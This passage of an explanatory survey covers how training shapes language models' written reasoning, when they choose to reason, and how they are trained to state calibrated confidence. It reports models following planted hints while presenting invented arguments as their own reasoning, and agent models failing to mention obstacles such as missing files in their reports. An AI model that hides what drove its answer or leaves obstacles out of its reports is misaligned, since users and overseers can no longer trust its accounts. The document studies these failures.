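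Dhoot and colleagues tested OLMo-3, whose developers publish its intermediate versions, at four stages of training. After supervised fine-tuning, the model followed planted hints most often but was also most open about it. It often worked out the right answer, noted that the hint conflicted with it, and wrote that it was following the hint anyway. After DPO, it followed hints less often, but when it did, it tended to construct an argument for the hinted answer and present it as its own reasoning. Later training with verifiable rewards reduced hint-following further but did not restore the openness.

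Both studies cover a single family of models. None of these experiments varied what human raters were told to prefer, so they test preference training in general rather than the effect of particular instructions to raters.

The evidence that reward models might favour responses that don't acknowledge a hint is more indirect. Chua and Evans asked GPT-4o to score pairs of responses that gave the same answer, where only one acknowledged the hint. Excluding ties, GPT-4o gave the higher score to the response that didn't acknowledge it 63% to 71% of the time, depending on which model had written the pair. The researchers used GPT-4o as a substitute for the reward models that companies use, which they could not examine.

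Other claims are still conjecture. Lanham and colleagues suggested that base models might rely more on their own steps, because they are trained to continue text consistently rather than to please a rater, but the study tested only models trained with RLHF. Lewis-Lim and colleagues suggested that their distilled models relied on written steps partly because they had no RLHF after distillation. A simpler explanation is that these models scored near chance when they answered without steps. The study also did not compare versions with and without RLHF.

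Removing human preferences from the reward doesn't guarantee that the written steps influence the answer, either. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* describes a small Qwen model trained with verifiable rewards on 40 tasks. On 19 of them, the steps had less influence on the answer after training. Where the steps ended up with little influence, training the model to answer directly improved accuracy about as much as training it to reason in steps. Fine-tuning the model on a small set of good solutions beforehand increased the steps' influence, as did adding a reward for that influence.

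## Training models to choose when to reason and to express doubt

Written reasoning steps use computation and keep the user waiting even when they don't affect the answer. After developers had trained models to reason at length, they looked for ways to limit the reasoning to questions where it helps, mostly those involving calculation or symbols. They also faced a second problem, which was that rewarding only right answers gives a model no incentive to admit doubt. Both problems would be easier to solve if a model could estimate its chance of being right. It could then reason when the steps would raise that chance enough, and tell the user how much doubt remained.

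### Settings and routers

The simplest solution is to let the user choose how much the model reasons, as DeepSeek did with V4. A developer can also cap the number of reasoning tokens, but a low cap can greatly reduce accuracy. In *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026), Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight Google model, solved 27.7% of a set of counting problems with at most 512 tokens of reasoning and 47.1% with no cap. Users also have to pick a setting before they know how hard the question is for the model, and many probably never change it.

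Some systems use a router, rather than the model itself, to decide when to reason. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used a router to send each message either to a fast model or to a slower reasoning model. Suppose a fast answer takes 1 unit of compute and a reasoned one takes 20. A router that sends 30% of messages to the reasoning model uses an average of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 20 = 6.7 units, about a third of the compute needed to reason every time. However, the router may send a hard question that looks easy to the fast model, which is less able to answer it. A system can instead have the fast model answer first and call the reasoning model only when the fast model's confidence is low, but this depends on that confidence being a good guide to whether the answer is correct.

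### Putting a price on reasoning

Developers can also train a single model to choose, by rewarding accuracy and charging for reasoning:

reward = 1 if the answer is right, or 0 if it is wrong, − c × (thousands of reasoning tokens)

The table uses invented numbers, with 2,000 tokens of reasoning and a price c of 0.1.

| Question | Right, direct answer | Right, with reasoning | Average reward, direct | Average reward, with reasoning |
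|---|---|---|---|---|
| A capital city | 98% | 99% | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| A competition problem | 30% | 80% | 0.30 | 0.60 |

Training with this reward favours reasoning only when the gain in accuracy exceeds the token penalty, so the model should name the capital at once and work through the competition problem. The best choice depends heavily on the size of the penalty. At 0.3 per thousand tokens, reasoning about the competition problem would give a reward of only 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, and the model would do better to guess.

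Lou, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *AdaCoT*, used fixed penalties instead of a price per token. They trained a ByteDance model with 150 billion parameters, of which it uses about 15 billion at a time, with this reward:

reward = quality − α₁ × (reasoning left out) − α₂ × (needless reasoning) − γ × (format error)

Each of the three items in brackets is either 0 or 1, so 100 tokens of needless reasoning receive the same penalty as 10,000. AdaCoT therefore controls whether the model reasons but not for how long.

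A separate model labelled each question as simple or complex, using written principles about complexity, subject and the depth of thought required. The labels don't completely determine whether reasoning or a direct answer scores higher. Suppose quality is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, α₁ is 0.2 and α₂ is 0.3. On a question labelled as simple, reasoning still scores higher on average if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 30 percentage points. On a question labelled as complex, a direct answer scores higher only if reasoning would lower that chance by more than 20 points.

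Training began with demonstrations, about 67% of which contained reasoning. The rest left the space for reasoning empty. The researchers then used PPO, first on mathematics and later on general requests, where they applied the penalties.

Almost every problem in the mathematics stage benefited from reasoning, so the model learned to reason about everything. On 1,000 everyday prompts, its choice of whether to reason matched the label only 50.6% of the time. Lou and colleagues fixed this by leaving one token out of the training loss, the one where the model either starts to reason or leaves the space empty. The model could then learn to reason better without changing how often it reasoned, and its choices matched the labels 81.3% of the time.

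The next table shows average scores on 15 tests for different penalties.

| Version | Penalty for leaving reasoning out | Penalty for needless reasoning | Questions with reasoning | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never reasons | – | – | 0% | 47.7 |
| AdaCoT | 0.1 | 0.3 | 43.1% | 59.7 |
| AdaCoT | 0.2 | 0.3 | 53.3% | 62.8 |
| AdaCoT | 0.3 | 0.3 | 65.4% | 64.3 |
| AdaCoT | 0.3 | 0.1 | 67.7% | 64.4 |
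| Always reasons | – | – | 100% | 65.0 |

With penalties of 0.2 and 0.3, the model skipped reasoning on nearly half the questions and lost 2.2 points. A mixture of the "always" and "never" models that reasoned on a random 53.3% of questions would score about 56.9, so the model was choosing when to reason fairly well. It had not lost any ability either, since the same version scored 65.3 when the researchers instructed it to reason every time.

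The same version of AdaCoT reasoned much less often on a sample of ordinary traffic than on the tests. It used reasoning for 3.2% of messages from phones and 12.5% of those from computers. The average reply fell from 377 tokens to 117 on phones and from 1,376 to 405 on computers. These figures don't measure whether users got equally good answers.

The last AdaCoT version in the table had the strongest incentive to reason, and it reasoned most often on the 15 tests. But on the everyday prompts, it unexpectedly reasoned on only 37% of those labeled as needing it, compared with 80% for the version with penalties of 0.2 and 0.3. A developer evidently can't assume that one set of penalties will make the model behave the same way on every kind of request.

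Lou and colleagues also tried having the model write a short remark about a question's difficulty before choosing whether to reason. In the version trained only on demonstrations, this raised the agreement between the model's choices and the labels from 79.5% to 85.8%. They dropped the remark from later training because it added tokens to every reply, including the great majority that needed no reasoning.

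### When reasoning gets in the way of instructions

Reasoning makes answers to some questions worse. In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on prompts with explicit rules. One of their two tests, IFEval, has 541 prompts with rules that a program can check, such as a minimum of 400 words or a ban on commas. The table shows the percentage of rules that five of the models followed. In the last two columns, the model itself or a separately trained classifier chose whether to reason.

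| Model | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning | Model chooses | Classifier chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 75.2 | 59.0 | 59.0 | 69.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.6 | 77.3 | 77.3 | 83.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 86.9 | 79.5 | 80.8 | 85.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6 | 90.2 | 90.4 | 90.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.2 | 84.3 | 85.3 | 84.2 |

Reasoning lowered the scores of 13 of the 14 models with reported IFEval results. It also lowered every score on the other test, ComplexBench, which combines several dependent rules. But the losses were small for the strongest models. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.3 on IFEval, less than 2 points below DeepSeek-V3.

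The researchers read the answers to find out what had gone wrong. After reasoning, models tended to focus on the content and break simple rules, such as a word limit. They also added helpful extras that broke a rule, such as an English translation in a reply that was supposed to be entirely in another language. Reasoning did help with some rules, such as producing valid JSON (a strict data format) or using the letter q six times.

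The two Llama models scored exactly the same when they chose whether to reason as when they always reasoned. The classifier recovered much of the loss from reasoning, but all five models in the table still did better on IFEval when they answered directly. The classifier is therefore useful mainly when a system has to handle such prompts alongside harder ones.

### Questions about images

Extra reasoning also does little for a model that has misread an image. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 prompts that people find easy. In one, the models had to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those at the front with no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and closely related prompts.

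Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with text and symbols. *Seeing vs. Counting* found a similar pattern while keeping the task more nearly constant, by giving models counting problems as either text or diagrams. Removing the 512-token cap raised Gemma 4 31B's accuracy by 19 points on text and 14 on diagrams, and a smaller Gemma model's by 30 and 13.

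Written steps preserve intermediate results, including mistaken ones. If a model sees three mugs where there are four, reasoning carefully from that count won't correct it. In *See, Think, Use* (2026), a chain of thought lowered a Qwen model's accuracy even further on questions where it had misperceived the objects in a picture, though it helped with some mathematics problems that included diagrams. *ThinkWise* (2026) describes a related failure, in which a long chain of thought drifts away from the image and follows language habits or a false premise. *ThinkWise* trains models to judge what they can see and how hard the question is before they reason at length.

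### A reward for stating the right confidence

A model that reasons at the right times will still get some answers wrong, and users need to know which ones to doubt. Rewarding a model only for correct answers encourages guessing, as ordinary tests do, and gives the same reward for a lucky guess as for a correct answer the model is sure of. If the model also states its confidence, that doesn't change the reward.

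Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, made the number count. In their method, called RLCR, the model reasons, answers, writes an analysis of its uncertainty and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is

reward = z − (q − z)²

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared error is known as the Brier score, which forecasters use to grade predictions such as a 70% chance of rain. The table shows the rewards for a model with a 60% chance of being right.

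| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.35 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 | 0.20 |

The model does best by stating 60%. To see why this holds for any probability p of being right, average the two outcomes:

p [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

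The average reward is highest only when q = p. Leng and colleagues' PPO-C instead favoured extreme values.

With q = p, the average reward is p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right, so the model gains nothing by choosing a worse answer that is easier to be sure about. Without the z at the start of the formula, it would gain from doing so, because a deliberately wrong answer stated with 0% confidence has no squared error, while an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stated with 60% confidence, has an average squared error of 0.24.

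Damani and colleagues show that some other scoring rules, such as the logarithmic score, fail for this reason. The logarithmic score subtracts the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. A calibrated answer with a 60% chance of being right would then earn 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average, so the model would score higher, at 0, by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence in it.

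### What RLCR changed

The researchers trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They tested it on new HotpotQA questions and six other datasets. For the third row of the table, they trained a separate model to predict whether the answers were right.

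| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other tests | Calibration error on other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

For the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward, accuracy and calibration error add up to about 100% on both HotpotQA and the other tests, so it must have stated almost complete confidence every time. Its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only because it was right more often. RLCR nearly eliminated the error on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by about 1 point. On unfamiliar tests, the RLCR model's error was still 0.21, and it sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

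Most of the improvement in calibration comes from training, and only a small part comes from reasoning about uncertainty. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip its written uncertainty analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09, and its average reply shrank from 249 tokens to 113. When they told the model trained with the ordinary reward to write such an analysis, its error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. A paragraph about uncertainty therefore doesn't by itself show that the stated confidence is accurate.

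Researchers disagree about how much RLCR reduces accuracy. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) found that RLCR ended 9.9 points less accurate on mathematics than a method that trains confidence separately from the model's answers. In other experiments, RLCR's accuracy ranged from 7 points below that of ordinary training to 1 point above it, depending on the model. The formula guarantees that accuracy and calibration don't conflict only for a model that maximises the reward. Training adjusts the same weights for both, and it can stop well short of that maximum.

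### Why models rarely try low numbers

Reinforcement learning can reinforce a confidence level only if the model sometimes states it. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three open models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers, even though many of the answers were wrong. If a model states 30% in only one answer in 1,000, only about 1.6% of groups of 16 answers will include that number, and GRPO can't learn from the other groups whether 30% would have scored better.

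RLCR therefore tended to shift the model between a few high confidence scores, which can improve the average without separating hard questions from easy ones. After RLCR training, Qwen3-8B was 39.1% less accurate on one set of mathematics problems than on another, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, adds a round of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and each answer gets a target confidence:

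target = 0.5 × (share of the 50 answers that are right) + 0.5 × z

If 30 of the 50 answers are right, the target confidence is 0.8 for the right answers and 0.3 for the wrong ones. The average target is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6, the model's actual success rate on the question. The researchers then pick equal numbers of examples for each target value, so the model is trained on low values as often as high ones. It learns the target confidence from all of these examples but the reasoning only from those with right answers.

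When RLCR training started from this version, calibration error fell from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on other subjects, and accuracy rose slightly. CalibSFT also improved four other reinforcement learning methods. Without reinforcement learning, CalibSFT made the model's confidence a poorer guide to which answers were right on other subjects, so both stages seem necessary. Gandhi and colleagues found a similar pattern for reasoning habits.

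*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) also found that stated confidence clustered on a few values after training with RLCR. Its method calculates confidence from the model's output probabilities instead of sampling a number as text. Training can then correct those probabilities directly, without waiting for the model to write a suitable number.

### Confidence in the reasoning

A model can reach a right answer through a faulty argument, and RLCR rewards it for being sure of that answer. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, have the model state two numbers, its confidence a in the answer and its confidence r in the reasoning. They subtract a further penalty from RLCR's reward:

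right answer: λ₁ (a − r)²

wrong answer: λ₂ r²

If the answer is right, the model loses reward when its confidence in the answer differs from its confidence in the reasoning, r. If the answer is wrong, any confidence in the reasoning reduces its reward. No one checks the reasoning itself, so r is still only the model's own estimate.

When Qwen3-8B was trained on mathematics, its calibration error on other subjects was 0.17, compared with 0.22 for RLCR, and its accuracy was slightly higher. On mathematics, the two methods differed by only 0.01.

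The extra penalty gives up RLCR's guarantee. If λ₁ and λ₂ are both 1, a model with a 60% chance of being right gets the highest expected reward by stating about 48% confidence. Smaller weights reduce this understatement, but the penalty always favours some. This helps correct an overconfident model and may explain part of the improvement, but it would make a perfectly calibrated model underconfident.

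### Confidence before, during and after reasoning

The methods described so far measure confidence once, after the answer, but a system that has to choose whether to reason needs an estimate before the first step. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (Li, Du and colleagues, July 2026) compared three ways of training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems: imitating a stronger model's correct solutions, learning from verifiable rewards, and on-policy distillation from the stronger model.

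The researchers measured confidence by how strongly the model favoured a few possible next tokens over the rest. They first measured it before the model began reasoning, and checked how often it was higher for a problem the model went on to solve than for one it failed, where 50% is chance. While the model was reasoning, they stopped attempts whose confidence dropped, which cut token use to 30% of the original amount, and measured the accuracy of the remaining attempts on AIME 2024. After the model had finished, they compared a vote among the most confident tenth of its solutions with a vote among all of them.

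| Training | Before: solved problem had higher confidence | During: change in accuracy | After: change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 53% | +8.1 points | −5.4 points |
| Verifiable rewards | 32% | +1.3 points | +5.4 points |
| On-policy distillation | 64% | +5.7 points | −5.0 points |

Each kind of training was best at a different stage. The model trained with verifiable rewards could identify its good solutions after finishing them, but before starting, it was more often confident about problems it would fail. A router that relied on this early signal would send many of the wrong problems to the reasoning model. The 32% figure may partly reflect how the model usually opens its solutions, since the measure uses only the probabilities for the first token. The measure also doesn't capture stated confidence, and the comparison covers only one small model.

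The result fits Nakkiran and colleagues' argument that a model which needs written steps to find an answer can't easily predict the outcome before writing them. If they are right, training a model to reason better won't automatically teach it when reasoning is worthwhile.

### Sure of the wrong answer

Training can also teach a model to predict the probability it will give to the right answer, a measure close to accuracy. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (September 2026), Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer trained ten small models to make this prediction before answering a multiple-choice question. Before training, the models' stated confidence was almost unrelated to that probability, with a correlation of 0.04. After training, the correlation was 0.73 on topics left out of the training data.

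On questions close to the training data, the predictions followed accuracy. Further away, they followed consistency, which is how strongly the model favours one option, whether or not it is right:

consistency = 1 − H / log M

H is the entropy of the model's probabilities, and M is the number of options. Suppose a model assigns 97% probability to a wrong option and 1% to each of the other three. Its accuracy on that question is 0.01, but its consistency is 0.88. A model that bases its confidence on consistency will be confident in the wrong answer.

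On medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with its consistency and 0.81 with its accuracy, and they were far too high when it reliably chose the same wrong option. On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, the correlation with accuracy was 0.99. When the researchers gave models trained on arithmetic science or medical questions, the models' predictions went back to following consistency.

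Yax and colleagues suggest that a model may have no internal signal that separates false beliefs from true ones, so consistency is the best general guide it has. That would explain why confidence training still works less well on unfamiliar subjects. It also means that such training can expose a guess, like the birthdays that changed with each attempt, more easily than a misconception the model repeats every time. Written reasoning might uncover some of these errors, but the experiment did not allow it and tested only models with up to about 14 billion parameters.

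### Declining to answer and admitting obstacles

Some questions have no right answer because they lack information or rest on a false premise. AbstentionBench, which Kirichenko and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests whether models decline to answer when they should. According to Damani and colleagues, it showed that models struggle with this and that training them to reason often makes them worse at it. A right-or-wrong reward would be expected to have this effect, especially if every training problem has an answer.

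RLCR does not reward declining either. Its average reward for a calibrated answer is p², where p is the probability that the answer is correct. This is never below zero, so even a very unlikely answer is not penalized on average if the model states a low enough confidence. If asked for an obscure person's birthday, an ideal RLCR model would still name a date but give it a confidence of less than 1%. A developer can turn such answers into refusals by withholding any that fall below a confidence threshold, provided the confidence is accurate on questions of that kind.

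An assistant that carries out tasks also has to report what went wrong. When OpenAI introduced GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November 2026, it reported that the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did in two of its alignment tests. Extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. Better calibration alone might not prevent them, because a model can accurately estimate its chance of success and still fail to mention a missing file.
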